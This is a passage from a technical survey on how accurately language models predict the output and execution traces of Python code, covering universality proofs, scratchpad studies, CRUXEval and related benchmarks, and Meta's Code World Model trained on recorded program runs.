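The rows make slightly different assumptions about attention and precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, proves a similar result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. For the five-item problem, the written steps are the orders after each line, and each requires only one rearrangement of the previous order.

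In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes down each action in place of a tape. To read the symbol at the current place, it adds up all the past moves to find where it is, looks for the last time it was there, and fetches what it wrote then. A model following Python code can find the value of x in much the same way, by looking for the most recent line of its trace that changed x. But the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, not whether training on text will find them.

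A small program shows the difference between the two ways of answering:

```
a, b = 1, 1
for i in range(6):
    a, b = b, (a + b) % 7
print(a, b)
```

Each time through the loop, a takes the old value of b, and b becomes the remainder when the sum of the old a and b is divided by 7. A model that writes out every pair gets (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 5), (5, 1), (1, 6) and (6, 0). Each pair takes one small addition of the two numbers in the previous pair.

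A model that must print "6 0" immediately has to fit all six updates into its layers or get the answer another way. Without the remainders, the program produces the Fibonacci numbers, so a model that remembers that the seventh and eighth are 13 and 21 only has to find their remainders when divided by 7. The pairs also repeat every 16 steps, so a model that has learned the cycle can give the pair after 1,000 steps, (6, 6), as easily as the pair after eight. Writing out 1,000 pairs would take longer and allow more errors. A correct direct answer to this program is therefore weak evidence that the model carried out the loop. The five-item programs are a better test because each line can rearrange the items differently.

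### The scratchpad experiments

In 2021, Nye and colleagues tested whether models benefit from writing intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". They used the same family of models as Austin and colleagues. For addition, the scratchpad held the digits and carries of the method taught in schools. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models trained to answer directly failed completely on the longer numbers, while models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were.

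The scratchpad's benefit came largely from writing the steps when answering, rather than from the extra information it gives the model during training. Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models trained with a scratchpad and training them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never used a scratchpad.

For programs, the scratchpad was an execution trace. The table gives the share of problems each method got right. "Examples only" means the prompt included a few worked examples and the model had no further training on the task.

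| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples only | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial Python programs, examples only | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial Python programs, after training | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written Python, trained on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written Python, with 17,000 more training programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

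The 26.5% depends on a lenient scoring rule. In the last line of the trace, the model kept writing the name of the function's internal variable instead of "output", so its score under the original rule was close to zero. For the human-written programs, a task counted as right only if the model got all three test inputs right, and Nye and colleagues left out programs with traces longer than 512 tokens. With more traces and millions of single-line examples, the scratchpad score reached 26.6%, though these scores are now of historical interest.

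With only 374 training tasks, writing the trace made the model worse. The results also show that a model can write a trace without relying on it. Counting each test input separately, the model trained on 374 tasks gave the right output 24.6% of the time but a fully correct trace only 6.7% of the time, so nearly three quarters of its right outputs followed a trace with at least one mistake. For the best model, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so fewer than one in ten of its right outputs followed a flawed trace. Its outputs are much better evidence that it was following the code.

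### How errors build up

Nothing forces a written step to follow from the one before. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about scratchpads, which store earlier results but do not check the transitions between them. Suppose that, whenever all the earlier steps are right, the model gets the next one right with probability p. The probability that all n steps are right is then

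```
p × p × ... × p  =  p^n
```

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 128 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 28% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 88% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows traces about ten times as long. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability on long programs.

The formula holds if errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real traces can be very far from meeting those conditions. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could write exact traces of artificial Python functions made only of very simple operations. Each prompt included worked traces of the same function on other inputs. The next table shows Llama 3.1 70B's scores when it was given four worked traces, alongside the scores the formula predicts from its result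 on the shortest programs.

| Average steps in trace | Traces fully right | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58.2% | (starting point) |
| 80 | 40.4% | 4% |
| 164 | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| 246 | 34.6% | 0.004% |

Accuracy fell with length, but far less than the formula predicts, probably because errors are concentrated in certain programs. A long trace mostly repeats the same few lines, and a model that handles a loop correctly twenty times will probably handle it correctly the next time. The longer worked traces in the prompt also showed each line being executed more often. A single per-step accuracy estimated from short programs therefore predicts accuracy on long ones poorly.

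Errors can also become more likely as a trace goes on. In traces averaging 125.8 steps, GPT-4o wrote an average of 112.5 correct steps before its first mistake, but it completed only 76.4% of traces without a mistake. Sun and colleagues found that it often failed near the end by skipping steps.

The effect of a mistake depends on the program. If the model writes (2, 4) instead of (2, 3) in the loop above and makes no other mistake, it ends at (2, 5) instead of (6, 0). That loop never turns two different pairs into the same pair, so correct later steps can't remove a single error. Rearranging five items has the same property, and *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that one wrongly copied command corrupted every later state. In other programs, a later step can remove the error. If a later line sets x to 0, an earlier mistake in x may not matter, and the final output can be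 right even though the trace is wrong. A model may also correct a mistake when it rereads its work, which the formula doesn't allow for.

### Short programs that take many steps

Some programs take one line to write and thousands of steps to run, with no known quicker route to the answer. One example is SHA-256, a widely used hash function:

```
import hashlib
print(hashlib.sha256(b"milk").hexdigest())
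```

The output is 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. To compute it, the interpreter mixes the message in 64 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. For a short message, this takes about 2,300 basic operations on 32-bit numbers. A model that wrote out every operation and got each one right 99.9% of the time would produce the correct hash about 10% of the time. The formula is probably more accurate here than it was for the simple loops, because almost any mistake changes the whole output.

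The theorems about fixed depth don't rule out computing this hash in one pass, since they concern inputs of unlimited length, but learning to do so from examples is harder. A model that has learned half the rules for addition makes better predictions than one that has learned none, so training can improve it gradually. But as far as anyone knows, learning half of SHA-256 doesn't help a model predict the output, so partial progress wouldn't lower the log loss until almost the whole procedure worked.

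Random numbers are a similar case when the program sets the seed. `random.seed(0)` followed by `print(random.random())` has exactly one right output, which is 0.8444218515250481 on any recent version of Python. Before producing that number, Python fills a table of 624 numbers in 1,247 successive updates, each depending on the one before.

These programs make good tests because a plausible guess has almost no chance of being correct. But the tester has to avoid common inputs. The SHA-256 hash of an empty string appears in many logs and manuals, and programmers often use the seeds 0 and 42, so a model could have memorised those outputs. If a model that can't run code gave the correct hash of a new, arbitrary string, that would be strong evidence that it had carried out the procedure.

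### Proofs that language models are universal

A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans proved that an existing language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, is universal when connected to an external memory. Ordinary software read the model's replies, stored values in the memory and assembled the next prompt. With a fixed set of prompts, the combined system simulated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The machine is small enough that Schuurmans could check every case the model would have to handle.

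Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed the external memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). Their system reads a few symbols at the front of a long string, adds one or two symbols at the end, and moves forward. They showed that 2,027 rules of this kind are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and wrote a prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all of them correctly.

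Both proofs use an existing trained model, so they establish more than the proofs that suitable parameters exist. But they assume a run of unlimited length, a memory or string that can grow forever, and software that always picks the model's most probable token. The last assumption prevents compounding errors, because if the model always gives the same reply in the same case, and gives the correct reply in each of a finite number of cases, it will never make a mistake. With any fixed chance of error per step, the probability of a run without errors, p^n, would approach zero as the run continued. In ordinary use, the text is limited in length, the software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and every prompt is different.

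The proofs are also weak evidence of what the model has learned. The second system would still be universal if a table with 2,027 entries replaced Gemini. The universality comes from the rules and the loop that applies them, and the model only has to follow each rule reliably. To run a Python program on this system, someone would have to translate it into symbols for the Turing machine, and even a short program could then take an enormous number of steps. A model could pass this test without having learned what `%` does in Python.

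## How well models predict the output of Python code

Most tests of how well models emulate Python have the model predict a program's output, then check the prediction against a real run. The model must have no tool for running code, because otherwise, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku*, it could get every answer from the interpreter without understanding the program.

### CRUXEval

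*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They come from a set of 102,000 written by a language model, Code Llama 34B. Each prompt named one of 69 built-in operations on strings, lists or dictionaries and asked the model for a function that used it and five inputs to that function. The researchers then ran the functions on these inputs to get the true outputs.

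They then discarded functions that imported other code, gave random results, raised an error, needed fractions or large calculations, or ran for more than two seconds. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes, and chose 800 of the remaining functions at random. One of them, with shorter variable names, is:

```
def f(s):
    t = s.rstrip("a")
    return t.rstrip("e")

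f("xxxxaaee")
```

`rstrip` removes every copy of a letter from the end of a string. The first line of the function changes nothing, because the string ends in e. The second removes both e's, so the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the two lines ran in the opposite order. That answer also fits what the function seems meant to do, which is to trim both letters.

An answer counts as correct only if it equals the true output. The score is the share of functions a model gets right in one attempt, averaged over several attempts. Gu and colleagues estimated that the choice of functions adds an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 63% when it answered directly and 82% when it wrote out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Even with these steps, it got 54 functions wrong in all ten attempts.

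### CRUXEval scores in 2026

The best models now predict nearly every output correctly. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on the original functions and on several altered versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three strongest models.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
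|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Original inputs, different instructions | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Variables renamed | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Code rewritten to do the same thing | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |

(The first three rows cover 684 functions. The last two use the full set, on which the original scores were almost the same.)

Spiess and colleagues made ten new inputs for each function by automatically changing the original input. Gemini 3 Pro did as well on these as on the published inputs, so its score can't come from memorizing published answers. It predicted the correct output for all ten inputs on 97% of the functions. CRUXEval is therefore saturated and can barely distinguish the best models.

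GPT-5.2's fall of nearly 20 points could be a sign of memorised answers, but in the third row, where different instructions told the model to track types and report errors, it scored about the same on the published inputs (76.2%) as on the new ones (76.0%). It may have recalled answers only when the whole prompt matched the published test, or something else may have differed between the runs. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings and did not report how much the models reasoned before answering. Differences in reasoning could also explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better.

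GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain functions. It was right on all ten new inputs for 56% of functions. With its overall accuracy of 79.6%, that figure would have been about 10% if its errors had been independent.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, used a different prompt and procedure and reported much lower CRUXEval scores, with 86.0% for a model they call GPT-5.2 and 76.8% for one they call Gemini 3. The size of the drop suggests that the test's set-up can affect scores more than the choice between two leading models does.

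### With and without written reasoning

Models still differ in how well they predict the output of longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Each case has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. The models had to predict the final output of both runs and, for the longer one, the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage right, with missing replies counted as wrong.

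| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

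Reasoning made more difference than the choice of model. Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning beat GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning on every task. This fits the argument that a model's fixed number of layers limits how much of a program it can follow in one pass.

Without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 14.5% of the long runs' final outputs right but almost none of the intermediate values. Part of the gap is because several intermediate values had to be right at once. But the gap also suggests that the model got many of the final outputs right without following the program, since a final output can be a single small number, which is much easier to guess.

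A right answer after a long run can also come from a shortcut. One contest program in the test works like this, with the variables renamed:

```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

For the short input, "00110", the loop runs five times and the program prints 9. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251502. But after k repetitions of "01", the total is always k × (k + 1), which gives 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on. A model that computed the first few totals and inferred the pattern could calculate 501 × 502 without working through the remaining steps. It could get the values in the middle of the loop in a similar way.

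Models generally did worse on longer runs. With reasoning on, four models together gave 339 answers that were right for a Python program's short input but wrong for its long one, and the reverse happened 26 times. The extra steps may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also changed the values and which branches ran. The hardest cases came from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about one NetworkX routine, and no other model answered any correctly.

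Any of these models may have been trained to predict what code does, so older base models, which were trained only to predict text, are somewhat better evidence of what models learn from ordinary text. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports direct-answer scores on 200 CRUXEval functions for models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 scored 17.5%, Code Llama 36.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 45.5%. Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training, mostly on code, which roughly doubled the score.

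### Slow programs, real projects and long traces

Other researchers have tested models on harder code than CRUXEval's small functions. Most of their published scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a better guide to what was difficult then than to what models can do now.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2025), in *SURGE*, tested 21 models on 1,160 problems in eight areas. Besides those in the table below, the areas include C++ programs whose output depends on the compiler and proofs in the formal language Lean. Lyu, Huang and colleagues, in *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*, present a successor, WoC, with the same number of problems, areas and models. These are some of the SURGE scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall:

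| Problems | Direct answer | Chain of thought | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Python programs | 88.0 | 96.0 | Exact match |
| Contest programs | 81.6 | 82.2 | Exact match |
| Whole code repositories | 57.3 | 62.3 | Varies by task |
| Scientific computing | 61.6 | 63.4 | Varies by task |
| Slow algorithms | 35.3 | 40.7 | Varies by task |
| Python programs with bugs | 51.4 | 62.2 | Overlap with the real error message |

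The rows aren't comparable, because some scoring methods give partial credit, such as for a list that is roughly in the right order. A program's running time is also a poor guide to how hard its output is to predict, since a model can sort a list without following the slow algorithm in the code.

In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran code from 744 real Python, C and Java projects and recorded what happened. They asked 14 models about small pieces of that code. No model got more than half of the single Python statements right. On blocks of three Python statements, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about 20% right. Models did best on comparisons and on statements that store a constant, and worst on arithmetic and calls to library functions. Adding the definitions of those functions to the prompt helped little.

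A model can answer some of the loop questions correctly without following the loop. Models predicted the number of repetitions better than the values after the loop finished. Roy and colleagues think this is because the number of repetitions often appears in the code, as in `range(100)`.

L0-Bench, the test of long, simple traces by Sun and colleagues, has 500 examples at each of its four lengths. Its programs use addition, subtraction and tests of equality, but not multiplication, remainders or "less than", which models could not carry out reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 95.1% of traces right when it reasoned first and 86.1% when it began the trace immediately.

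Running a model repeatedly on the same programs helps to distinguish occasional errors from rules it hasn't learned. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, got 86.6% of traces right in a single attempt. When Sun and colleagues ran it 31 times and took the most common trace, its accuracy rose to 96.1%. Most of its errors must therefore have been occasional, since a model that had learned a wrong rule would tend to repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 6.5% to 11.5%, and for two thirds of the programs it never wrote a correct trace in 31 attempts.

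### Which programs are harder

Spiess and colleagues counted how many times the program checked a loop or if condition during each run. Averaged over their 14 models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one check and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did no worse on runs with more checks. The number of branches in the source code seems to matter less. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports no consistent link between that number and errors. None of these tests varied only the depth of nested loops.

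Models predict strings less accurately than other types of data. Rahmani found that strings made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the wrong answers from a model trained on execution traces. Gu and colleagues suspected that tokenization caused some of GPT-4's string errors, since a token often contains several letters and the model may have to remove or count individual letters.

A prompt can make models seem much worse at predicting errors than they are. CRUXEval's standard prompt asks for a value and doesn't mention errors. When Spiess and colleagues used it with inputs that made the functions fail, GPT-5.2 identified the right error 14.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 48.6%. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised the scores to 80.6% and 98.2%, so most of the original failures came from how the models interpreted the question.

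### Right answers without emulation

Every function in CRUXEval is called `f`, so a model can't predict the output from the function's name, but it can still use the variable names. One function takes two strings called `prefix` and `s`, and removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the reverse of what the names suggest. The inputs are "hymi" and a longer string that begins with "hymi", so there is nothing to remove and the answer is "hymi". GPT-4 instead removed "hymi" from the longer string. If the programmer had used the names in the usual way, the same answer would have been correct and would have counted as successful emulation.

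*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how names affect models' predictions of the output of 37 classes (groups of related functions) and 96 contest programs. The researchers changed only the names and told the models to reason step by step. On the contest programs, names that are hard to tell apart, such as long strings of 1s, lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score from 80.2% to 56.4% and DeepSeek V3's from 99.3% to 91.8%. Le and colleagues take such drops as evidence that familiar names help models recall memorised patterns. If so, misleading names should lower scores the most, but on the contest programs they lowered them less than the confusing names did. Some models may simply have mixed up variables that looked alike.

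They tested for memorised outputs more directly by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counting how often a model gave the old answer. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs. Llama 4 Maverick gave the old answer 9 times on contest programs with the original names, 5 times with confusing names and 3 times with misleading ones. DeepSeek V3 never did so on those programs. The counts are small, but it is hard to explain without memorisation how a model could give the exact output for an input that had been replaced.

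On yes-or-no questions in CodeSense, some open models scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

Testers can catch lucky answers by also asking about the steps a program takes. REval, another test, includes questions about which lines run, what the variables contain and what the program prints. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes REval's consistency score, which penalises a model for getting a later question right after getting an earlier one wrong.

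Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the reasoning behind every correct answer about 479 contest programs. The experts judged the reasoning flawed in 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 50% of Mistral's, both small models, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The programs had been public since 2024, so the two larger models may have seen them in training. Sound written reasoning makes a lucky guess unlikely, but a model that had seen the answer in training could also have written a correct explanation for it.

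## Training models on recorded program runs, and where they still fail

Web text often includes a program's output but rarely the values its variables held as it ran. A code world model is a language model trained on execution traces, which record those values. The best-documented large one is Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM), released in September 2025. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes how the team built it. Meta also published the model's parameters, so other researchers could study its errors closely.

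### How Meta recorded the runs

Python can call a function of the programmer's choice each time it moves to a new line, enters or leaves a function, or hits an error. Debuggers, the tools programmers use to watch a program run, rely on this feature. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) explains that each call passes on the line, the local variables and the kind of event. Saving this information throughout a run produces a trace.

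Most code on the web comes without inputs to run it on, so Meta's team had Llama 3 70B, one of its earlier language models, write some inputs. The team made more by fuzzing, which generates semi-random inputs automatically.

| What the team ran | Amount |
|---|---|
| Python functions found online | Over 120 million functions |
| Solutions to programming contests, written by a language model | 33,000 programs, 70,000 traces |
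| Tests that come with software projects | About 70,000 project versions |

The contest programs included correct and incorrect solutions. The team dropped runs of these programs that took more than 10,000 steps. Another model rewrote about 75 million of the traces in plain English. The team kept only the versions that ended with the right output, a check that can't catch every mistake in the earlier steps.

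This data came after CWM's general training on text and code and before its training as an assistant. The same stage also included 3 million sessions in which AI agents used shell commands to work on software projects.

### What a trace looks like

Rahmani, who studied CWM's errors, used this function as an example in his prompts:

```
def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):
        y += y * i
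    return y
```

The trace of `f(1, 3)` is below. Each row gives the variables just before a line runs, then the line itself. Two dots mean a value hasn't changed since the row above.

| a | b | y | i | Line about to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | `def f(a, b):` |
| .. | .. | | | `y = a` |
| .. | .. | 1 | | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | 0 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | .. | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
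| .. | .. | .. | 1 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | 2 | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | 2 | `y += y * i` |
| .. | .. | 6 | .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| .. | .. | .. | .. | `return y` |

The trace ends with the returned value, 6. In the real format, special tokens separate the parts, and the variables appear as quoted names and values. The traces leave out global variables and any effects outside the function, such as writing a file.

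The model gets the source code and a mark showing where to start, and must write out the rest of the run. At each step it has to work out which line runs next (the control flow) and how that line changes the variables, and it can get either wrong.

### CWM's results on CRUXEval

Meta's team tested CWM on CRUXEval's 800 short functions in four ways. For a direct answer, the model gave the output immediately. For a one-step trace, it used the trace format but skipped to the returned value. In the other two tests, it wrote the full trace or reasoned freely in English before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs before and after reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, which rewarded the model for solving coding and mathematics problems.

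| Method | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| One-step trace | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Free reasoning | 83.3 | 94.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the full trace method scored highest. Reinforcement learning added 11 points to free reasoning and almost nothing to the full trace, so free reasoning then scored higher. It used an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the full trace. General-purpose models have since passed all these scores.

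Two examples in *CWM* show the strengths of writing a trace and of reasoning in English. In one, a function starts with the list [1, 3, −1, 1, −2, 6] and repeatedly inserts a copy of one of its elements. CWM got this right when it wrote the trace. When it reasoned in English, it correctly wrote out the list after three insertions, with four 1s at the front, but then took the fourth element to be 3 instead of 1. It repeated the mistake when it checked its work.

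The other function contains this line, where `sequence` is "hosu" and `value` is "o":

```
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The letter o is at position 1 (Python counts from 0), and 4 // 3 is 1, so i should be 0. The trace format allows only one step per line of code, however much the line does, and CWM gave i as 1. It followed the rest of the code correctly from that wrong value and returned "osu" instead of "hosu". When it worked through the same line in English, it split the line into four small calculations and got the right value.

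CWM predicted single steps more accurately than final outputs. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines it wrote matched the real run exactly, while 88.0% of its final outputs were right.

To measure how much the traces contributed, the team trained smaller models (8 billion parameters) on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the models' score on CRUXEval, which tests how well they predict what code does, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The share of real software bugs they could fix barely changed (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them).

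Traces don't always help this much. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) compares versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, after further training on different data. With one training method, the model predicted 60.1% of outputs correctly when trained only to write code from descriptions, against 51.2% and 57.5% with two kinds of trace. With another method, the versions trained with traces did slightly better, at 57.2% and 58.2% against 55.6%.

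### Predicting whether a program will stop

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, though many particular cases are easy to decide. A recorded run is always finite, so no trace can show that a program runs forever. To judge whether one does, a model has to reason about runs it could never see in full.

Meta's team built a test from 230 small Python programs, half of which always stop. For each program, the model had to say that it always stops or give an input on which it runs forever. The team ran the program on that input and counted the answer as right if the program was known not to always stop and was still running after five seconds. A model that answered "it stops" every time would score 50%.

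| Method | CWM | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 37% | 49% |
| Brief written steps | 55% | 68% |
| Full reasoning | 94% | 94% |

Scores can fall below 50% because a model that correctly predicts that a program runs forever still fails if it gives the wrong input. Qwen3 32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, did as well as CWM or better with every method, so the results are no evidence that trace training helped.

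In one published answer, CWM computed g(1) to g(6) for a function g that calls itself three times. It got 1 each time and concluded that g returns 1 for every positive number. This is true and easy to prove, but CWM mostly generalized from the six results. The team was surprised by the high scores and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, since infinite loops in real software are rare and occur within large bodies of code.

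### Other ways to write a trace

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared several trace formats earlier in 2025, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows how often each version of the model predicted the right output on CRUXEval.

| Further training | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Final outputs only | 49.3% |
| Traces listing every variable at each step | 78.7% |
| Traces listing only the variables that changed | 79.7% |
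| Current state only, updated line by line | 73.3% |

In the last format, the model sees the program and its current state but none of the earlier steps. This saves space, but the state has to contain everything the model needs to predict the next step. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, for example, a state that records only the current letter, a, could belong to the first or third pass. The researchers therefore added to the state a count of how many items the loop had used.

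This format did worst of the trace formats on CRUXEval's short functions but best on long runs. On a program that counts in binary, the model got the right result for eight of nine inputs with this format, compared with five using traces of changed variables and four using full traces. Its longest correct run took 14,055 steps. If each step were independently 99.9% likely to be right, a run that long would succeed less than one time in a million, so the model must have been far more reliable than that on this program. The program repeats the same few operations, which probably made its steps easier to predict.

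The gains barely carried over to writing code, as with Meta's small models. The best trace mixture raised the share of programming exercises solved on the first attempt from 56.7% to 58.5% on one test and from 52.2% to 53% on another.

Other researchers have changed how the traces are made. In *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*, Eguchi and Akiba wrote a Python interpreter that prints a detailed trace as it runs, then trained a model to write such traces before answering. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes traces in 14 programming languages. To avoid needing a recording tool for every language, a language model adds 15 to 25 commands to each program to report the program's state. Each program is run three times, and about 75% are discarded because their traces are empty or differ between runs.

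### Jumping through a program

Programmers using a debugger rarely step through every line. They tell it to run to a chosen line, step over a function call or continue to the end of the current function, and then look at the variables. Beck and colleagues trained models to respond to these commands. They took CWM's recorded runs, chose debugger commands at random, and kept only the states at which a real debugger would have stopped. The models therefore had to predict the state at the next stop without writing the steps in between.

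After training on 50 billion tokens of this data, CWM predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval's outputs in a single jump to the end of the function. The original CWM scored 58.1% in its own one-step format. The score rose to 83.2% when the prompt also named the line that returns the result, but in a function with several return lines, naming the line reveals something about the path the run takes.

These scores are not far below the 87.7% that CWM got by writing full traces. The original model had seen few jumps in training. Because CRUXEval's functions are short, its fixed number of layers was evidently not what limited it on most of them. Accuracy still fell steadily as the model had to skip a larger share of the run.

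Most of the remaining errors were in variable values. The models usually predicted the right line even when they got a value wrong.

Beck and colleagues also trained the models to work backwards from a program's output to an input that could have produced it. Different inputs can give the same output, as when a program sorts a list, so any input that produced the output counted as correct. The retrained CWM found a correct input for 66.5% of the functions.

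### Using simulated runs to correct code

A model that can predict what code does could use that ability to check its own programs. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming contest problems, which come with a few sample inputs and their correct outputs. They trained models on about 80 million plain-English descriptions of recorded runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of what contest programs print.

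The original CWM correctly predicted the output of its own contest solutions 57.7% of the time on one set of problems and 68.6% on another. A version trained only to predict outputs reached 85.0% and 88.6%.

The researchers then trained a version of CWM to use its predictions. It wrote a solution, simulated it on each sample input, compared the predicted outputs with the correct ones, and then submitted or revised the solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the same two sets.

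| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Feedback from simulated runs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Feedback from real runs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Simulated runs gave about half the improvement that real ones did. On CodeContests, revision corrected a wrong solution in 10.4% of attempts and broke a right one in 5.0%. The procedure also depended on training. Qwen3 32B, which had not been trained for it, solved fewer problems when it used the procedure, because it often mispredicted outputs and ignored the feedback. According to Maimon and colleagues, the main weakness of simulated runs is heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms.

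### Why strings cause so many errors

When Rahmani tested CWM on CRUXEval, it got 85.0% of the functions right by writing traces. String outputs were overrepresented among its errors. The imbalance was greater on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that he turned into questions about what the code outputs. Strings made up 17% of the outputs in that test but 44% of the wrong answers.

To study this more closely, he nested simple functions so that each worked on the result of the last. With five nested functions, CWM made no mistakes on true-or-false values, whole numbers, single letters, lists, sets or dictionaries, but it did much worse on strings.

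| Nested string functions | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 25% |

CWM got these string functions right 95.3% of the time when they appeared alone. If errors were independent, it would have gotten five nested functions right about 79% of the time. Nesting made each function harder, probably in part because the functions turn ordinary text into odd text, by inserting hyphens between letters or alternating capitals, and the next function has to work on the result.

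The comparison between strings and other types is imprecise. Rahmani tested 100 programs at each depth for strings but only 10 for each other type. A model that is right 75% of the time would get 10 out of 10 about once in 18 tries. The other types together give 70 correct answers out of 70, which is much stronger evidence of high accuracy. But the functions also differed in difficulty. Those for numbers included doubling and taking the absolute value, while those for strings included rotating the text and replacing vowels with digits, so some of the gap may come from harder operations.

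Rahmani blames tokenization for the string errors. Take this line:

```
"a-.-.b".rsplit("-.", maxsplit=2)
```

The code splits the text at the separator "-.", starting from the right and making at most two cuts. The separator occurs twice in a row, so the correct result is `['a', '', 'b']`, with an empty string in the middle. CWM output `['a', '-', 'b']` instead.

The model gets these tokens:

| Text | Tokens |
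|---|---|
| The separator | `-.` |
| The text to cut | `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.`, `b` |

The separator is a single token that doesn't appear in the tokenized text. To find it, the model has to know which characters each token contains. It also has to split the middle token, `.-`, because the dot ends the first separator and the hyphen begins the second. The correct answer has an empty string at that split, but CWM's answer has a hyphen there.

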